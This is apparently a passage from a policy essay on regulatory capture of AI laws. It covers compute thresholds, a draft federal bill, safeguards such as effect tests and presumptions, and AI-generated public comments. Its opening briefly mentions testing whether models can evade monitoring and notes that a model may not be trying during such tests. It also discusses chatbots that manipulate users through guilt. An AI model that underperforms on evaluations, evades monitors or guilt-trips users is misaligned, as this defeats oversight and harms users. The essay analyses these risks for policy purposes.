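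He would also track general capability after all training, whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the laboratories would check the results. These measures are closer to what people fear, but each leaves more to judgement. Whether a model is judged able to evade a monitor depends on which monitor is used, how hard the testers tried, and whether the model was trying during the test. A company could dispute these measures more easily than a perplexity score, even if it would find them harder to cheat on.

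Pachocki did not present perplexity as sufficient, and he acknowledged that it leaves out later stages of training. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its flaws, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they prefer an imperfect standard that could be amended to no standard. They also warn that if companies kept finding better methods but did not use them, a thief or a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

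The companies that a limit would bind are now choosing the unit in which people discuss it. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described this kind of agenda-setting. One innocent explanation is that only the laboratories have the data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some secrecy to publish their figures. But an official who wanted to set a perplexity limit would depend on those companies to know whether 0.89 was strict or meaningless.

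### Strict rules that favour the strongest firms

Most of the concern about lobbying is that companies weaken definitions. The opposite concern is that leading companies want strict rules because their rivals will find them harder to bear. Suppose that complying with an AI safety law costs every company $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 10% for a startup that earns $20 million. The large company might willingly accept the cost if the law drove the startup out of business.

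In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written was circulating in Congress. It treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation, Sacks said that the cutoff was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models and could give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

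Four days later, McCandlish in effect replied by disclosing that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore miss capable models. He also said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

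This weakens Sacks's factual premise. If several leading models fall below 10²⁶, they exceed a 10²⁵ line by less than a factor of ten, and a startup near that line might be building something quite powerful. The disclosure does not cover every model, though. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum user Vladimir Nesov noted that the disclosure is consistent with the largest Claude models using more than 10²⁶.

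It is a less complete answer to the charge of favouring incumbents. Covering more of Anthropic's models hurts it less than covering one model hurts a startup, because most of the cost is in setting up a safety team and legal procedures once. Company size therefore matters more than model size. IT之家 describes the 10²⁵ threshold as applying to the models of large developers, so the answer to Sacks depends largely on how the bill defines "large". A revenue test like California's $500 million would exempt nearly every startup today, but not one that grew past it, which may be what Sacks meant by "eventually".

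The history of SB 1047 is evidence against the simple claim that large AI companies support strict rules in order to crush smaller rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta could most easily have afforded to comply with the bill, but all three opposed it. A company can also sincerely want rules that happen to help it, and those rules may be good ones.

Both worries about capture apply to Anthropic's draft. Its compute threshold is low enough to cover many models, but the government could block only those that threaten severe harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, uses the same figures to determine which risks a company must write about, while the draft bill would use them to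 determine which models the government may keep off the market.

With such a high bar, the burden would probably be paperwork for small developers and Anthropic alike. Officials would block hardly any models unless they could show a danger that nobody has yet seen. A safety group might therefore accept the compute threshold and oppose the harm threshold, while a startup would do the reverse. Both would rely largely on numbers that the leading laboratories supplied, because most laboratories still keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

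## Safeguards against hollowing out, and the evidence for them

Most of the safeguards that could protect a ban on AI harms are older than AI, and regulators in other fields have tried many of them. Evidence on how well they work is patchy. Researchers have studied agencies far more than legislatures and have rarely followed a single definition over time, so for several safeguards the best evidence is what happened to the AI laws themselves.

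Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, treat capture as a matter of degree. It is weak if industry influence makes a regulation worse than it could have been but still better than nothing, and strong if the regulation ends up doing more harm than good. In their notation, a regulation has benefits $B$ and costs $K$, and capture destroys value $C$. Capture is strong when

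$$B - K - C < \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest net benefit that justifies having the regulation at all. Suppose that a ban on manipulative AI would bring benefits of €100 million a year and cost companies €20 million in testing and legal advice, and that any net benefit is enough ($\eta = 0$). Lobbyists could destroy nearly €80 million of the benefits and the ban would still be worth keeping. If they hollowed it out completely and the costs stayed the same, the public would be €20 million worse off than with no ban. In practice the costs would fall too, but not to zero, because companies would still pay lawyers to tell them that the ban did not apply.

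Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and think existing defences such as comment periods, courts and the press work better than critics assume. Calabria (2016), in an article that shares the title of their book, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, is more pessimistic and argues that the best prevention is often not to regulate at all.

Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring regulatory capture by how far policy drifts from what the statute intended. This test works for an agency, but not for a ban that lobbyists narrowed before it became law. Most AI bans are statutes, so the wording legislators choose matters more than any safeguard on the officials who apply it.

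### Drafting

Lawmakers can make a ban cover a system's effects as well as its maker's intentions, which removes the defence that nobody meant any harm. The EU's manipulation ban offers some evidence that this works, because its wording left the European Commission little room to grant the marketing association FEDMA's request for an intent test. Texas lawmakers wrote intent into their ban, so a regulator there could not have removed that requirement by interpretation. But the EU text also shows how this safeguard can fail. Parliament let intent back into the same sentence with the word "purposefully", which the Commission then had to interpret broadly to limit the damage.

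Lawmakers can also write that manipulative techniques "include" certain examples, instead of defining what the term "means". Companies then gain less from persuading officials to adopt a narrow technical meaning, such as a 50-millisecond limit on subliminal images. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices combines a general test with a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, so regulators can act quickly against common tricks and still pursue new ones. But judges often read general words in light of the examples beside them, so if every example involves a hidden technique, a court may conclude that the ban covers only hidden techniques. Lobbyists can also bargain over each example.

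A presumption shifts the burden of proof. Once a regulator has proved a basic fact, such as that a chatbot repeatedly used guilt to keep people talking, the company has to disprove the rest. Companies hold most of the evidence about their products' effects on people, and a presumption gives them a reason to disclose it. The EU has long used this approach in discrimination cases. Its new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, let a court presume that a defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes proof too difficult and the victim shows that the link is likely. Neither example involves fines of up to 7% of turnover, and courts are warier of presumptions when penalties are heavy. Large companies can also pay for studies to rebut the presumption, while small ones may not be able to afford them.

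Some laws contain a clause against weakening them. The 2020 ballot measure that created California's privacy agency lets the legislature amend the law only in ways that further its purpose. Because this clause binds only legislators, it did not stop the agency from narrowing the definition of automated decision-making in 2025. A clause that also covered rules and guidelines would bind the agency too. If the clause were in an ordinary statute, however, the legislature could repeal it and weaken the ban on the same day.

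A power to add practices lets officials extend a ban without new legislation. The European Commission can already add uses to the AI Act's high-risk list, unless Parliament or the Council objects, but only a new law can add a ban to Article 5. With such a power, the Commission might have closed the gap for sexual images before a public scandal forced action. However, the power would move decisions to a setting where Parliament has less say, and Dür and colleagues found that business is at much less of a disadvantage in such settings. Letting the Commission add bans but not remove them would limit this risk. American courts might not accept broad powers of this kind because, as Caputo explains in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the Supreme Court now expects Congress to authorise major policy choices clearly.

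### Procedure

Officials could log every meeting and message about a possible rule, including those before a draft. Murphy (2012), in *Enhancing the Role of Public Interest Organizations in Rulemaking via Pre-Notice Transparency*, proposes that agencies publish these contacts promptly in a searchable electronic form. A campaign group would then learn that chatbot companies were discussing the meaning of "manipulation" with officials in time to ask for its own meeting.

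Experience suggests that logs of outside contacts expose an imbalance without correcting it. The White House office that reviews rules logs its meetings with outsiders, but industry supplied most of the visitors when the Center for Progressive Reform counted them in 2011. The head of the EPA promised in 1983 to run the agency "in a fishbowl", but industry still had far more recorded contacts than public interest groups did before the air-toxics drafts. Murphy expects only a modest improvement, since no realistic measure would remove the difference in resources. Logs also leave out some people, such as the assistants of members of the European Parliament.

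Legislators could go further by publishing each draft with a note of who asked for each change. This would help most in the trilogues, where negotiators settle the wording of EU bans in private. California's privacy rules came closest to this, because the agency published each successive text with summaries of the comments and its replies. Readers could use that record to trace the narrower definition to business requests, but publishing it did not prevent the narrowing. The record also included the legislators' letter that CalChamber had drafted, which shows how easily a company can make a request in somebody else's name. Carpenter and Moss compare capture and its prevention to a game of cat and mouse, in which each side adapts to the other.

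Listing a lobbyist's name beside a change would not prove that the lobbyist influenced it. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, which protected existing stations from competition. Moss and Decker, whose study Moss and Carpenter summarise, found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence, although historians had long treated the decision as a classic case of capture. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported it.

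Regulators could also require commenters to disclose who funds them. Bertrand and colleagues found that non-profits became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company after receiving its grant, and disclosure would let officials see that connection. Their study is good evidence that officials lack this information, but it did not test whether officials would treat comments differently if they had it. Companies could avoid disclosure by routing money through a trade association or a university department. The requirement would also burden small charities, some of whose donors have good reasons to stay anonymous.

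An agency could be required to give written reasons whenever it narrows a definition and to name the products the definition would no longer cover. American agencies must already answer serious objections to a draft, but most of those answers go to people who want the draft changed. A duty to explain narrowing would also help people who want the draft to stay as it is. If the duty failed, it would probably be because agencies wrote boilerplate. Love found that agencies often discuss comments at length to protect themselves in court while changing nothing, and officials could similarly narrow a rule and write that they had done so for clarity.

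### Does procedure itself favour companies?

Safeguards like these may make matters worse. In *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, published in The Regulatory Review, Pierce argues that court-enforced comment procedures add years to important rules and favor whoever can afford to file detailed objections. Pierce cites the EPA study and Kimberly Krawiec's research on the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Banks and their associations filed carefully argued comments and accounted for 93% of the meetings with officials, while members of the public mostly sent short, general comments that insulted the banks. Pierce contrasts this with a steamboat safety commission that cut explosions by over 80% in the 1850s, when no court could review its rules.

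Murphy explains that American courts built much of this procedure in the 1960s and 1970s to help public interest groups. The courts required agencies to disclose their data and answer material comments, and they let the beneficiaries of regulation sue. But companies had more money to spend on using these rights, and agencies responded by settling most questions before publishing a draft.

Legal scholar Steven Croley, whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss, replies that companies would watch an agency closely under any system. Standard procedures mainly help everyone else, because a campaign group or journalist can find out about a rule without having contacts inside the agency. The EPA figures support this. Public interest groups made about 0.4% of the recorded contacts before a draft, while people who wanted stricter rules submitted about 4% of the comments. Both shares are small, but abolishing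 the comment stage would leave only the earlier contacts, which are less balanced.

Pierce's evidence has other weaknesses. The most striking figure about the banks concerns meetings, which the comment procedure does not require. The steamboat commission is a single success, and nobody knows how many rules from that period failed. Pierce's other example of fast, unreviewed action is the 2008 rescue of the financial system, in which the government did not keep its distance from the industry. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee have also questioned whether procedure delays rules as much as Pierce says.

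The objection is still a good reason not to let companies sue over every new safeguard. If a court could strike down a ban because officials had logged a meeting late, companies would search the logs for mistakes. A court could instead order the officials to publish what was missing and leave the ban in force.

### Participation

Governments can pay someone to argue the public's side. This helps because each user loses too little to spend time reading a draft. Schwarcz, in *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs*, studied such programmes in American state insurance regulation. According to Moss and Carpenter, the analysis suggests that the programmes work best when the representatives share a clear purpose and have expertise and public legitimacy. An advocate working on chatbot rules who could not explain how a model learns to make people feel guilty would probably achieve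 little. The government could also cut the advocate's budget or appoint someone who won't challenge the industry.

In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting public interest groups see the information that the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with companies, and sue under the same law. They argue that regulators and companies cooperate best when the same people deal with each other repeatedly and have some discretion, but that these conditions also encourage capture. Rotating staff or removing their discretion would reduce both cooperation and capture, while adding a third party lets the cooperation continue under observation. They also conclude that some forms of capture are desirable, which makes sense if an official who trusts a company's engineer ends up writing a better rule.

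*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, so giving some of them regulatory powers would not serve the general welfare. The groups also disagree among themselves. Campaigners who wanted a wide ban on manipulation wanted a narrower one on sexual images, partly to protect sex workers and sexual health information. A regulator choosing one group for the seat would be taking a side. Local officials might be a less controversial choice. Yackee found that they made constructive comments on US transport rules and could counterbalance business.

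Officials can also weight replies so that many replies from one side do not look like a consensus, or read a random sample from each type of respondent. Giving each group equal weight would correct the totals in a lopsided consultation, such as the one on the Article 5 guidelines. However, someone would have to decide which group each respondent belonged to, and companies could fund new organisations in the underrepresented groups. Weighting also would not reduce the influence of a single well-argued request to add the word "knowingly".

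A citizen panel is a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence and make recommendations. It would include users like Ana, who would never answer a consultation. The Commission held one on virtual worlds in 2023. Panels seem better suited to judging cases than to wording a ban. Members could decide which of twenty described products a ban should cover, and lawyers could then check whether the draft covered the same ones. The organisers would still choose the cases and the experts, so companies would lobby over those choices instead.

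### Comments written and sorted by AI

AI makes it easy to fake large numbers of public comments. Even before AI, a few campaigns accounted for most of the growth in comments. Marcum and Paine (2026) report in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that agencies published an average of 279,000 comments a year on the main federal website between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. They point out that the law does not require agencies to consider the number of comments, so a large volume should have little direct effect on a federal rule.

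But reporters and politicians do count comments. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file on Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, and the site added that number to the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report testing this on one docket, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about research grants when the real number was about 164,000.

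Floods of comments probably matter more where a board votes. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality board voted seven to five against a rule to phase out gas appliances, after receiving some 20,000 suspicious emails. Skerry (2026) says AI generated the emails in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, but the agency did not reach a definite conclusion. The agency contacted about 175 of the senders and only five replied, three of whom said they had not written, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Somebody evidently sent emails in other people's names, but five replies are too few to show how many were false, and people whose names had been misused had more reason to reply.

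Agencies are poorly prepared for comments written with AI. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2026 that the IRS, the federal tax agency, had no way to identify such comments and no policy on them. One proposed rule on digital assets had drawn 44,821 comments. The IRS has software that finds near-identical comments, but AI can write a different one for each sender. IRS officials say they must consider every unique comment, whether a person or AI wrote it.

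California has responded with SB 1159, which its governor signed on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). As introduced, the bill provided that AI systems are not members of the public under the state's open-meeting and rulemaking laws (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1159*, 2026). In the U.S. House, H.R. 9643 (2026) would make each federal agency adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments. Neither approach is easy to apply to a real person who asks a chatbot to improve a letter, and a legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), acknowledges that AI has made it easier for people to take part. Checking each sender's identity would stop many fake comments but would deter some genuine commenters.

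Caputo suggests that agencies use AI to group comments by the issue they raise and publish the weight they give to each kind. Form letters could count as a sign of public concern but not as independent technical evidence. He also suggests that agencies offer a chatbot that explains a draft and helps people write useful objections, which might narrow the gap in expertise that Pierce complains about. But Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warns that officials might change rules because of convincing but invented personal stories. Campaigners, too, could be tempted to invent them, since a fake account of a chatbot ruining somebody's life might help to widen a ban.

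Some agencies already use AI to read comments. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposal. This is a bad way to spot requests to narrow a ban, because a company that writes "we strongly support this ban and suggest limiting it to knowing manipulation" would probably count as a supporter. An agency could plant a few such comments to test whether its software flags the requests.

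Using commercial models to process comments on AI law also creates a conflict of interest, because the supplier may be one of the companies the law would bind. The US Department of Transportation plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Caputo recommends that agencies sign contracts that let them audit the software and switch suppliers, and that they have enough in-house skill to check its work. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, is studying how they process comments, including their use of contractors and AI (described in Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog).

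### Independent knowledge

Scientific panels and in-house experts make officials less dependent on companies for information. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) identifies that dependence as an opening for sophisticated interest groups. A panel of outside scientists can tell officials whether a proposed threshold for "significant harm" fits the evidence on sleep or addiction. The AI Act provides for such a panel, but the panel's work centres on general-purpose models. Panels can fail if their members share the industry's outlook or have funding ties to it, as some members of the Commission's 2018 expert group on AI did.

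The evidence for in-house staff is somewhat better. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers, as Moss and Carpenter recount. The health agencies had developed their own scientific expertise and were more independent of the industries they regulated. The four agencies have very different politics, though, so expertise may not be the cause. James Kwak suggests also appointing officials as devil's advocates. For a manipulation ban, such an official could look for harmful products that a proposed definition would miss.

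Regulators struggle to keep experts, because an engineer who can examine a chatbot's training can earn far more at the company that built it. American agencies are also losing expert staff and some of their independence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the long-standing rule that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president.

Regulators would still need contact with companies even if they had more in-house knowledge. Reiss (2012) argues that industry can help regulators avoid unintended effects, and that whether a close relationship serves the public is an empirical question. Expert officials can better tell when a company's warning about a draft is genuine.

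### After a ban takes effect

A scheduled review lets lawmakers repair a ban that covers too little. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that repeated reviews also make capture harder, because companies have to win each time. But each review also gives companies another chance to narrow a ban they failed to stop. The Commission's 2026 review of Article 5 lacked enforcement cases to learn from. A better review would publish how many reported incidents met each element of a ban. If nine in ten failed to meet the same element, lawmakers would know which words to change.

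Courts can strike down an agency's decision to narrow a rule if the agency cannot justify it. Judges are probably harder to capture than regulators, and environmental groups won most of the decided challenges to the air-toxics rules. But a court can act only if someone has the right to sue. One person interviewed by GAO worried that the IRS might write rules that give away revenue, because usually only taxpayers harmed by a rule can challenge it. A user who loses protection under a narrower AI rule could face a similar obstacle. Courts are also little help when the legislature itself wrote the narrow definition.

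Private lawsuits let victims act when a regulator will not. California's companion chatbot law allows injured users to claim at least $1,000 per violation, which makes small cases more worth bringing. Such suits help when enforcement is weak but not when the law is weakly worded, because users can sue only over what the law covers. The suits may also push companies to settle claims with little merit.

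When a ban requires proof of intent, whistleblowers can supply the internal evidence, such as an engineer's ignored warning about guilt trips. The EU's whistleblower rules now cover breaches of the AI Act, and California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers, although New York dropped similar protections from its law. These protections may be worth little if the ban is defined narrowly, because an employee who sees harmful conduct outside the ban has no breach to report.

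Publicity may be the best-supported safeguard after a ban takes effect. Moss and Mary Oey studied three cases in which poorly organised interests beat well-organised ones, and in each, lawmakers acted after the press published horror stories. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's objections, after reports of contamination at Love Canal. Similarly, the EU's ban on sexual images followed a scandal over the chatbot Grok. But news coverage favours dramatic harms, so a chatbot that deprives thousands of people of an hour's sleep each night is unlikely to cause a scandal.

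### A redrafted ban on manipulation

An effect test, an open list and a presumption would fit into a short ban. The following version is invented:

> No one may supply or use an AI system that manipulates or deceives people, by design or in effect, if this distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Manipulation includes appealing to guilt, fear or loneliness to stop a person from leaving, and giving rewards unpredictably to prolong use. These examples do not limit its meaning. If a system repeatedly uses a listed technique, the authority shall presume that it impaired people's decisions and changed them, unless the company shows otherwise.

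An inspector investigating Ana's chatbot could open test accounts, say good night and record the replies. If the chatbot repeatedly used guilt, the company would have to show that this did not change what users decided. It could compare users who received a plain "good night" with users who received the usual reply, and it would have a good answer if equal numbers stayed. The authority would still have to prove significant harm.

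The table applies the redraft to requests that trade associations made to the Commission and to two invented ones.

| Request | Device that blocks it | Cost to lawful businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Require intent or gross negligence (FEDMA) | Effect test | A careful company could break the ban by accident |
| Count only intended uses (ACT) | Effect test | Companies must test for behaviour they did not plan |
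| Cover only techniques that users cannot notice (invented) | Open list, since guilt trips are noticeable | Lawyers cannot be sure what else counts |
| Make the authority prove that each user would have decided differently (invented) | Presumption | Companies must keep records and run comparisons |
| Require very significant harm (FEDMA) | None | None |

The effect test would burden honest companies more than the other safeguards would, because a model can develop manipulative behaviour despite thorough testing. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by borrowing the defence in the EU's ban on sexual images, which protects sellers that took reasonable precautions. The defence would let some harmful systems through, but it would also give companies a reason to look for manipulative behaviour.

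The open list creates uncertainty for products that persuade people for their own good. The presumption would not apply to an app that mentions his daughter's wedding to a man about to buy cigarettes, because the app is not using guilt to stop him from leaving. The general ban on manipulation might apply, although the app would have a strong defence because it does him no harm. A language tutor that asks "shall we practise again tomorrow?" should also be safe, but its makers might pay a lawyer to confirm this, and a small company might delete the question.

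The benefit of the presumption depends on how often authorities struggle with proof. Suppose that a ban has five elements and that an authority can prove each one in 80% of 1,000 real cases of harmful manipulation, independently of the others. It could prove all five in about 328 cases. If the presumption applied in every case and covered two of the elements, the authority would have to prove only the other three, which it could do in 512 cases. Even if companies rebutted the presumption in a tenth of those, about 461 would remain, roughly 40% more than without the presumption.

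None of the three devices would stop lawmakers from replacing "significant" with "very significant" or delaying the ban by two years. They also don't change the definition of an AI system, so the company could still have a copywriter write the guilt trips in advance and argue that no AI system had manipulated Ana.
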